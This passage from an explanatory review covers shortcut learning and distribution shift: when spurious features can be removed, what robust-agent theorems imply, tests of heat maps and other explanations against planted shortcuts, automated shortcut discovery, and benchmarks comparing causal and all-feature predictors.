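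Knowing the environments helps only if they differ enough. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse linear models with normally distributed data. If the spurious features behave the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. In one setting where their behaviour differs, halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of samples needed from each. Discarding three quarters of the environments has the same effect, so a few very different hospitals can be more informative than many similar ones.

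Removing a feature can also be difficult. Converting an image to greyscale removes colour completely, but covering the metal token on a radiograph would not hide which hospital the image came from. Zech and colleagues found that most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) reports that, in an experiment on photographs of celebrities, removing hair colour made a model less robust to whether the person wore earrings.

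Many repair methods need labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five repair methods on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, but four of the five needed these labels. Labelling by hand is often infeasible, and an automated tool that groups images by their heat maps worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or when few images lacked it.

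Finding the stable feature may also take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find it from a manageable amount of data, but would take exponential time. No fast algorithm exists for these problems if a related problem is as hard as they assume. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that ordinary datasets are this hard.

Finally, the remaining features may not predict the label well enough. If shape matched the label only 60% of the time, removing colour would help only if colour matched it even less often. The shift might also affect shape, for example if a new camera blurred the outlines. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* proves that removing a spurious feature can raise the error even when that feature is independent of the label in both the training and the test data. The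 feature may be related to other features that the training data cover poorly, and removing it changes how the model handles them.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Binkyte and colleagues support their position partly with a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). In this theorem, an agent is anything that makes a decision based on observations to achieve a high score, called utility. A classifier is an agent whose decision is its prediction and whose utility is its accuracy. An agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest it could have achieved.

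The shifts in the theorem are interventions on the environment. Each one changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as flipping every colour or setting every label to "no". The shifts also include mixtures, which apply different interventions with given probabilities. Someone tells the agent which shift has occurred, and the agent must decide well without retraining. Its policy π after a shift σ has to satisfy

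$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta$$

where U is utility, π* is the best policy after that shift, and δ is the largest regret allowed.

Suppose this holds with δ = 0 for every such shift, and that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, those decisions are then enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. If δ is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model of the environment is enough to work out a good policy after each shift.

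In the toy images, an agent's decisions can reveal whether the label determines the colour or the colour determines the label, which the training data cannot. Suppose someone flips every colour. If the label determines the colour, the labels stay the same and red now goes with "no", so the agent must reverse its rule to keep its 90% accuracy. If the colour determines the label, the labels change with the colours, so the agent must keep its rule.

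An agent's decisions can also reveal probabilities. If an observer hides the colours, makes every shape a circle, and sets the label to "no" in a randomly chosen share p of cases, the probability of "yes" is 0.75(1 − p). The best answer changes from "yes" to "no" when this probability falls to one half, at p = 1/3. An observer who didn't know how often circles lead to "yes" could raise p until the agent's answer changed, then calculate that frequency as 0.5 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 0.75. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points like this one to recover the whole causal model.

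*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory.

### Why the theorem doesn't show that explanations help

The theorem assumes that an agent is already robust and concludes that the agent has learned about its environment. It gives no reason to think that explaining a fragile model would make the model robust.

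The causal model in the theorem describes the world, while an explanation describes the predictor. "Colour determines the answer" is a complete causal account of the colour model, and it is true whether colour causes the label or the label causes colour. The converse theorem doesn't support the argument either, because it requires a causal model of the environment and knowledge of the shift, and an explanation of the predictor provides neither.

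The theorem's standard of robustness is stricter than stable accuracy. The shape rule scores 75% no matter how the link between colour and label changes, so it is robust to that change in the usual sense. But when the link reverses, its regret is 15 points, because an agent told about the reversal could score 90%. If someone set every label to "no", the shape rule would score 50% and the best rule 100%. A developer who only wants protection against a change in colour can use the shape rule, which contains no causal model of the images.

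What it means for an agent to have "learned" a causal model is also disputed. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the term "world model" misleading because the theorem is about behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent may not use anything like it internally. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, concede the same about a related theorem on agents that can achieve many different goals.

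The post also objects that real agents have to detect a shift through their senses rather than being given a description of it. One of the theorem's authors agreed in a comment that the set-up is unnatural, but replied that coping with an unknown shift is harder than coping with a known one, so an agent that can cope with an unknown shift must have learned at least as much as one that needs the description.

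The theorem does bear on the argument's second premise, that someone can tell which features will fail. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to new conditions can involve a hidden causal discovery problem. In the toy case, the same training data are consistent with either direction of the arrows, but the two directions require opposite responses when the colours flip. An explanation computed only from those data and the model trained on them therefore cannot determine the right response. The developer needs other evidence, such as an experiment, data from different environments, or knowledge of how the labels were produced.

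## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can paste the tag into some images and count the changed predictions. Explanations would be more valuable if they could reveal a shortcut the developer hadn't thought of. Adebayo and colleagues devised the test with pasted tags to find out whether explanations can do this.

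### Planting shortcuts on purpose

They trained models to estimate age groups from hand radiographs, grade arthritis in knee radiographs and recognise dog breeds. For some models they first added a shortcut to the training images of one class: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then ran the pasting test on every model, for the stripe and the blur as well as the tag, and called the result the spurious score. For a model f, a shortcut c and the class j that it marked in training,

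$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(f(x^{+c})=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

where x with +c is the image x after adding the shortcut. Shortcut models had to score above 0.85, and normal ones below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. The team therefore knew what a good explanation of each model should show.

They tested four kinds of heat map, all based on gradients, and two other methods. TCAV, one of the methods tested earlier on restaurant reviews, needs the user to define each concept with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. Three measures describe how each method performs:

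- Known-shortcut detection compares a shortcut model's explanation of an image containing the shortcut with an ideal explanation that highlights only the shortcut. High similarity is good.
- Cause for concern compares a shortcut model with a normal one on images without the shortcut. High similarity is bad, because someone who saw only such images would notice nothing wrong.
- False alarm compares the two models on images with the shortcut. High similarity is bad here too, because the normal model then appears to use a shortcut it ignores.

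For heat maps, similarity means a standard index of how alike two images look, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for hand radiographs were:

| Shortcut and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
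| Tag: known-shortcut detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known-shortcut detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it, and none reliably highlighted the blur. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models resembled the ideal tag-only map slightly more than those of shortcut models did (0.76 against 0.71).

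Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps of ordinary images wouldn't alert anyone to an unknown shortcut. The cause-for-concern scores don't quite establish this. When the shortcut was a tag, the maps of the normal model and the shortcut model were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, by the paper's own rule of thumb. However, two normal models might differ just as much, and none of the measures compares them. A developer also usually has no normal model to use for comparison.

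TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, and produced no false positives. It didn't detect the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between shortcut models and normal ones.

When a model relied on the tag, the training images that influence functions ranked as most influential for a tagged image were more often tagged themselves. To notice this, a user has to choose a tagged image and look for tags in the results. A common quality check, which counts how many of the most influential images belong to the same class as the test image, was misleading because shortcut models did better on it than normal ones.

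### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts and others didn't. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
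|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group's median rating of the shortcut model fell below the midpoint of the scale. Heat maps and TCAV made people less enthusiastic about it, but a rating of 3 would stop few people from deploying a model. Even with a warning, only the people who saw TCAV results rejected the shortcut model. The warning also lowered the normal model's rating in two of the four groups, which suggests that part of its effect was to make people suspicious of any model.

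### Confirming a suspicion and forming one

The spurious score is a causal explanation, and a better one than any the participants saw. It measures how changing one feature affects the model's prediction. But someone has to think of a feature before they can write the code that adds it. A model that scored near 0 for the tag, the stripe and the blur could still rely on the make of the scanner.

Integrated Gradients is an interventional method that needs no such list, but it did about as well as the other heat maps. It varies pixels, so the user still has to recognise a shortcut in the resulting map, which is feasible for a tag in the corner but very hard for a blur spread over the whole background. Methods that cover parts of an image also can't test the effect of a tag on an image that doesn't have one. The scores themselves may mislead too, as the impossibility theorems show.

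Software can instead propose the concepts. A method called ACE does this by cutting images into segments and testing them with TCAV. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step on their images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of cases and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that the earlier measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared across kinds of explanation. To show this, they scored made-up heat maps. Perfect maps got 1.000 for known-shortcut detection, and maps of pure noise got 0.965.

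Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without it, and generated explanations from 70 of each. The second classifier learned to tell from a single explanation which group a model came from. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is guessing. On two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, the scores were:

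| Explanation | dSprites: square, stripe, noise | 3dshapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

The perfect score for heat maps on 3dshapes held even for images that didn't contain the square and came from classes the square had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person to the shortcut. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about shortcuts in a form people can't perceive.

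That corrects the earlier paper, but it doesn't help the developer find a shortcut she doesn't already suspect. The second classifier was trained on 70 models that had the shortcut, so the shortcut was unknown only in that nobody had described it. A developer who could train those models would already know what to test for. The two groups of models had also been trained on different images, so the classifier may have detected traces of that difference rather than reliance on the shortcut.

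### Heat maps that follow the image instead of the model

In a well-known success story for heat maps, researchers explaining a classifier of horses and cars saw the maps highlight a photographer's watermark, which turned out to be more common in one class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in both classes.

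One experiment trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the picture. In the balanced version, half of the images of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third version had no watermarks. The networks trained on the confounded version clearly used the watermark as a shortcut, since their AUC was 0.92 on new images with the same imbalance but 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both.

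The team then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, to test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermark's area by the average across the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whichever images the network had trained on. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, while training on confounded rather than balanced images explained 2–3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

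Clark and colleagues ask whether importance reflects how informative a feature was in training, which is different from whether the model relies on it. A network trained on balanced images may use the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath. A watermark may also disrupt the predictions of a network trained without any, and the watermark got the highest importance in these networks. In both cases the output could depend on the watermark, and an importance map that highlighted it would be correct. The study didn't measure reliance directly, for instance by counting how many predictions changed when the watermark was added.

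In a second experiment, whose result is harder to dismiss, the team reversed the colour coding so that large numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as before. The pictures were the same, but the watermark now lowered the importance that SHAP and one of the other methods assigned to its area. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. This is probably partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's slope by its distance from a reference value. If the reference is zero, pixels coded with small numbers are assigned little importance however the network uses them.

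Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images, whether or not brightness had indicated the class in training.

They tested only one type of network, with default settings for each method. Still, anyone who sees a watermark highlighted in a heat map should treat it as a suggestion that the model relies on the watermark, and then test this as Adebayo and colleagues did, by adding the watermark to other images and checking whether the predictions change.

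### Generating suspicions automatically

Intervention may work well for confirming a suspected shortcut, but something else has to suggest which features to test. A generator can do this by searching for any realistic change to an image that alters the model's prediction. Delzer and Bender call the result a true counterfactual if it changes a causal feature, such as the mouth when the model is detecting smiles, and a false one if it changes something else. A false counterfactual can reveal a shortcut nobody had suspected. The search can also produce a change that looks like random noise, from which the user learns nothing.

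Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, make the search more orderly. Their method, DiDAE, starts from a dictionary, a list of directions in the internal representation of a large image model, each of which ideally stands for one visual concept. It then works in four steps:

1. Approximate the classifier's output by a weighted sum of a few directions, which become the candidates.
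2. Push an image's representation along one candidate direction, as far as values seen in real images allow.
3. Have a generator draw the resulting image, and run the real classifier on it.
4. Count the direction as confirmed for this image if the classifier's answer changes and a check shows that the intended component moved.

The method ranks the directions by confirmed changes, and a person looks at before-and-after pairs to decide which are shortcuts.

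In one test, Bender and colleagues selected training photographs so that a jet of water indicated a fireboat rather than a lifeboat. The water jet ranked first, with 92 confirmed changes. The approximation in step 1 predicted 309 changes for a direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire", the second most of any direction, but running the real classifier confirmed only 4 of them.

The edited images also showed that a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars, trained on ordinary photographs, relied on both graffiti and rail tracks. Earlier researchers had reported the graffiti shortcut, but nobody had reported the tracks. This is the clearest case here of an explanation method finding an unsuspected shortcut. However, many of the edits redrew the whole scene, often leaving an empty track with no railway car, so they changed far more than one feature. The shortcut also did little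 harm. Among test images with tracks, the classifier got 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars wrong.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose shortcuts that a text classifier might rely on. The model reads examples without their labels and writes each possible shortcut as a small program, such as a check for negation. The method keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits each pattern out of some texts while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure how the classifier's probabilities change.

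Ravuru and Srivastava looked for shortcuts in classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task with well-documented shortcuts. The method rediscovered the main ones, word overlap and negation. Of its ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten but affected neither model, so a search based only on correlation would have wrongly flagged it as a shortcut the models used.

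The confirmation step rejected every pattern it could test in two sets of film reviews that a classifier had to label positive or negative, 5 in one set and 8 in the other. Words of praise go with positive labels in these reviews because they express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect. Rewording a review without changing its opinion barely changed the predictions.

On a dataset of toxic online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared the method's proposed patterns with eight identity groups that annotators had marked because classifiers often go wrong on them. The patterns covered six of the groups, missing only "male" and "female". The ten words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the groups. However, the measured effects are upper bounds, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. The method also can't find a shortcut, such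 as a topic or a style, that nobody can write as a rule about the text.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to seven large language models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Another language model read 30 sample applications per task and proposed concepts that might affect the decisions. The researchers then compared decisions on pairs of applications that differed in one concept, using up to 2,500 applications. They reported only concepts that influenced decisions but that the models rarely cited in their written reasoning, so someone reading the reasoning would miss them.

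Arcuschin and colleagues' method found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as other effects that they hadn't. Signs of good English raised loan approvals by 2 to 5 percentage points in three models, a formal tone raised them by 3 to 4 points in two, and Spanish ability raised one model's rate of job interviews by 4 points. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular concepts. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases planted this way. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified them as biases the model had mentioned.

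Testing a search on planted biases doesn't measure how many natural biases it misses. Repeating the search gives some idea. In five runs on one model, it found a gender effect every time and an English proficiency effect four times. But repetition can't reveal a concept that the model generating the candidates never proposes, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. DiDAE has a similar limit, since it can only test directions in its dictionary. All three methods use intervention to rule out wrongly suspected shortcuts, but they can find only shortcuts that are among the candidates.

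People must also decide which of the confirmed features are shortcuts. In Bender and colleagues' study, the first author made that decision for the railway cars and boats. Good English might be fair to consider in some decisions but unfair in a decision about a loan. Editing existing photographs can't show whether tracks will keep indicating freight cars, because that depends on where future photographs come from.

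## Whether models built on causes of the outcome generalise better

One rule for choosing features is to keep those that cause the outcome and drop the rest. The reasoning is that a cause should work the same way at every hospital, whereas a correlation may not carry over. A theorem supports this rule, but the rule has done badly on real data. The experiments compare models trained on different sets of features and don't test explanations. They therefore bear only on premise 2 of the argument for causal explanations, that someone can tell which features will fail, and premise 4, that the remaining features predict well enough.

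### The worst-case guarantee

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the theorem before testing the rule. Suppose the outcome Y is a fixed function of its direct causes plus random noise, and call the parameters of that function θ with the label "causal". Let 𝒬 contain every distribution that someone could produce by setting the features to chosen values. Then

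$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\bigr]$$

where ℓ is a loss such as the squared error. For each predictor, the supremum finds the intervention under which that predictor does worst. The predictor built on the causes has the smallest worst-case error.

A small example shows why. Let X be a cause of the outcome and Z an effect of it, with Y = X + ε and Z = Y + η, where ε and η are independent noise terms with variance 1. Consider predictors of the form aX + bZ. If someone sets X to x and Z to z, the outcome is x + ε, and the expected squared error is

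$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-ax-bz)^2\bigr]=\bigl((1-a)x-bz\bigr)^2+1$$

An adversary can make this error as large as she likes by choosing an extreme z, unless b is 0, or an extreme x, unless a is 1. Only the predictor Y = X keeps its error at 1 under every intervention.

To apply this guarantee to a new domain, a developer has to assume that:

1. The features include all the direct causes of the outcome.
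2. The shift acts only on the features, so the causes still produce the outcome in the same way.
3. No hidden factor affects both the causes and the outcome. Otherwise, an ordinary regression on the causes won't recover the causal parameters.

Even when all this holds, the guarantee covers only the worst case, so another predictor may do better in the domain where the developer will use the model.

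### How strong the shift has to be

In the example, the best predictor before any shift is X + ½(Z − X). Its error is 0.5, half that of the causal predictor. Now suppose that a new domain adds a constant m to Z, perhaps because a laboratory calibrates its equipment differently. A predictor of the form X + b(Z − X) then has an error of

$$(1-b)^2+b^2(1+m^2)$$

With b = ½ this equals 0.5 + m²/4, which exceeds the causal predictor's error only when m is above about 1.41. A developer who drops Z to guard against a smaller shift gets a less accurate model in both the old and new domains.

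If m is never larger than 1.41, a compromise that sets b to ¼ keeps the error at or below 0.75, while the error of each of the other two predictors can reach 1. *Anchor regression* (2018) develops this idea for linear models. Its method interpolates between ordinary regression and two-stage least squares, a standard way to estimate causal effects, and guarantees performance against a limited class of shifts. The paper warns that causal parameters may be too conservative when the shift is mild.

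In synthetic experiments, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only when the shift was strong. When Fokoué simulated a strong shift with shapes and colours, a standard model's accuracy fell to 14%, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%.

### Effects of the outcome can be stable too

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives an example of a strong shift under which the causal predictor isn't the best choice. One classifier used a feature whose link to the outcome changed, and its error rose from almost zero in the training domains to 50% in the new one. A classifier that used only the direct causes had a 20% error in every domain. The best classifier used only an effect of the outcome, and its error was small in every domain because the outcome always produced this effect in the same way. This is consistent with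 the theorem because the theorem allows interventions on every feature, including that one.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, describe a model that predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms and is used across populations with different skin tones. One symptom will look different in the new population, but another may not. If it doesn't, a model that uses this symptom along with the causes is just as stable as one that uses only the causes, and probably more accurate.

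Kostin and colleagues give an exact rule for cases with no hidden confounders. The developer drops each feature that the outcome directly causes and the shift alters, along with everything those features influence, and keeps all other features. For the toy images, the developer drops colour only if the process that colours the images is going to change. The developer can't tell this from the causal graph alone, because it doesn't show which mechanisms will change.

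### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested the simpler rule on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task uses tabular data divided into domains, and the models had to predict outcomes in a domain they hadn't trained on. They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal set added features that may affect the outcome, including those that the outcome may also affect. A feature was anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

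In the diabetes task, the domains are racial groups and the model predicts whether a person has a diagnosis. The main groups are:

| Group | Features | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status | Research links them to the risk of diabetes, and diabetes is unlikely to change them |
| Added in the arguably causal set | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, mental health and others | They affect the risk, but people may also change their habits, gain weight or suffer distress after a diagnosis |
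| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, health insurance | Diabetes makes the diseases more likely, and its cost encourages people to get insurance |

Of the 25 features in this task, 4 are causal, 17 are arguably causal (including those 4) and 6 are anti-causal.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. They tuned each method over 50 trials and chose the settings that were most accurate on held-out data from the training domains. The main results come from 42,000 models, and the robustness checks from another 460,000.

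Models with all the features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, in both the training domains and the new domain, up to error bars. Models with the arguably causal set were also more accurate than models with the causal set on all 16 tasks, in both kinds of domain and up to error bars. Using only causal features didn't make accuracy more stable. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the training domains to the new one with all the features than with the causal set. The causal set had the smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, where its model always predicted the more common outcome.

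Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models using only these features predicted no better than a constant answer in the training domains, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones raised accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks. A feature that is uninformative alone can still help a model interpret other features, as breakfast did with the glucose reading in Martin and Haufe's example.

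The sets of causal features were often tiny, which makes the main comparison hard to interpret. For predicting how long a patient stays in intensive care, only 5 of 7,491 features were causal. On 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models mostly predicted the more common outcome. Much of their disadvantage may therefore come from having too little information rather than from unstable relationships between the features and the outcome. This still counts against premise 4, because a developer who kept only clear causes would have the same problem.

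The arguably causal set allows a fairer comparison. On 15 tasks, models using this set had about the same drop in accuracy as models using all features. In some tasks, however, the two sets are nearly the same. The arguably causal set contains 39 of the 40 features for sepsis and 42 of the 46 for hospital readmission.

Nastl and Hardt expected to have misclassified some features, so they removed each causal feature in turn, added other features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and drew 500 random subsets for each task. With one exception, they found no subset that significantly beat the full set of features in the new domain. This is good evidence that their result doesn't depend on a single mistake. But a random subset usually drops many features at once. A developer who had read an explanation would be more likely to remove one well-chosen shortcut from the full set, and the check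 doesn't rule out that this would help.

The exception was ASSISTments, where a model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Some subsets of the features did better than the full set, and all of them lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding. This skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so a model built on all the causes would have included the feature that hurt performance. An explanation that showed the model relying on it would probably have reassured the developer. Nastl and Hardt can't explain the result and leave it to later work.

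They stress that their findings don't contradict the theorem. They doubt that its assumptions hold in data like these, and point out that causal effects vary from place to place. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, for example, but much less in California. They also suggest why using every feature works. If the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and the features predict the outcome equally well for each kind, then the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others. A flexible model with plenty of data can come close to that predictor, and removing features only takes it further away.

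### Training methods that search for stable features

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues tested on coloured digits, is meant to find stable features without anyone sorting them by hand. It splits the model into a representation φ, which extracts information from the input, and a classifier w, which turns this information into a prediction. Training then solves

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(\,\cdot\circ\varphi)\text{ in every environment } e$$

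where R with the superscript e is the average loss in environment e. The classifier has to be the best one for every environment at once, given what the representation passes on.

Suppose colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment of toy images and 90% in another. If the representation keeps only colour, the correct probability of "yes" for a red image is 0.8 in the first and 0.9 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. If it keeps only shape, the probability for a circle is 0.75 in both, so the same classifier is best in both and the condition holds. The method works here only because it compares probabilities, since the best yes-or-no rule for colour is the same in both environments.

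Two related methods use simpler criteria. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in loss between environments, and Group DRO minimises the loss in the group where the model does worst.

These methods have shown little advantage over ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a set of seven datasets with several domains each, and compared nine algorithms on it. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised method. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. For example, a developer has to decide how strongly to penalise instability, usually without data from the new domain to guide the choice.

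Nastl and Hardt found much the same with tabular data. They tested invariant risk minimisation, REx and three similar methods on the eight tasks that had enough training domains. None improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

Algorithms that infer causes from data fared no better. One of them, invariant causal prediction, finds every set of features whose link to the outcome is the same in all training domains, and keeps the features common to all these sets. It returned causes on only 1 of 6 tasks. Another, the PC algorithm, returned causes on 4 of 14 tasks. It listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but Nastl and Hardt regard this feature as an effect of unemployment.

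Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why methods that try to identify stable features perform worse than ordinary training. The available domains usually don't contain enough information to identify those features, and even the right stable features may predict poorly in the domain of interest.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) adds that a method can enforce the wrong kind of stability. Suppose a disease produces a symptom in the same way everywhere but is more common at one hospital. The probability of the disease given the symptom then differs between hospitals, so invariant risk minimisation would reject a useful symptom. A better condition here is that the symptom is equally common at every hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. If the features cause the outcome instead, that condition can discard information the model needs.

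Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, measures how badly the model violates each of three such conditions and gives most weight to the one the model can satisfy while still predicting well. On coloured digits, it beat approaches that use a fixed condition, and it achieved the best reported accuracy on three of the DomainBed datasets. These results are more encouraging than the earlier comparisons, but the method assumes that the data fit one of three causal structures and that the training environments differ enough to distinguish those structures.

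### Hidden causes that change between domains

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, suggest why non-causal features succeed. Tables rarely record everything that affects an outcome. In the data on food stamps, for instance, a state's economic policies may influence both household income and the need for help. If such a hidden confounder differs between domains, the link between the recorded causes and the outcome changes. A feature with no effect on the outcome can then be useful as a stand-in for the confounder.

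Their regression example has a hidden confounder U, a recorded cause X, an outcome Y and a stand-in W. Leaving out the noise, the equations in one version are

$$X=0.3\,U,\qquad W=0.1\,U,\qquad Y=X-2U$$

U averages −2 and 2 in the two training domains, and 0 and 4 in the two test domains. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 if U stays the same. But the training domain where U averages 2 has a higher average X (0.6 against −0.6) and a much lower average Y (−3.4 against 3.4), so in a regression on the combined training data, Y falls as X rises. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

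To see how much the stand-in helps, suppose that U varies within each domain with a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for W and 1 for X and Y. With unlimited training data, linear regression gives these mean squared errors:

| Predictor uses | Weight on X | Training domains | Test, U averages 0 | Test, U averages 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1.07 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 37.6 |
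| X, with its weight fixed at the true effect | 1 | 21.0 | 5.0 | 69.0 |
| X and its average in the domain | 0.45 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| X and the stand-in W | 0.53 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| X and U itself | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even knowing the exact effect of X isn't enough to predict Y well, because most of the variation in Y comes from U. The theorem doesn't apply here because the features omit U, a direct cause of Y. Adding W, which has no effect on Y, greatly reduces the error in both test domains and restores the correct sign for X. The domain's average of X also helps, because it indicates the level of U. Reddy and colleagues found that invariant risk minimisation, REx and Group DRO learned the same wrong direction as a plain regression on X.

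They then compared Nastl and Hardt's feature sets on some of the same tabular tasks. The average accuracy in new domains was:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
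| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With every method, models trained on all features beat models trained on only the causal features, by 3 to 7 points. But most of this gain came from the arguably causal features, and three of the five methods did slightly worse when the remaining features were added. These averages come from randomly chosen settings. With tuned settings on five tasks, a neural network averaged 80.9% in new domains and invariant risk minimisation averaged 65.5%. Invariant risk minimisation scored lower partly because its training was unstable. On the diabetes task, it averaged 43% with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs must have failed almost completely.

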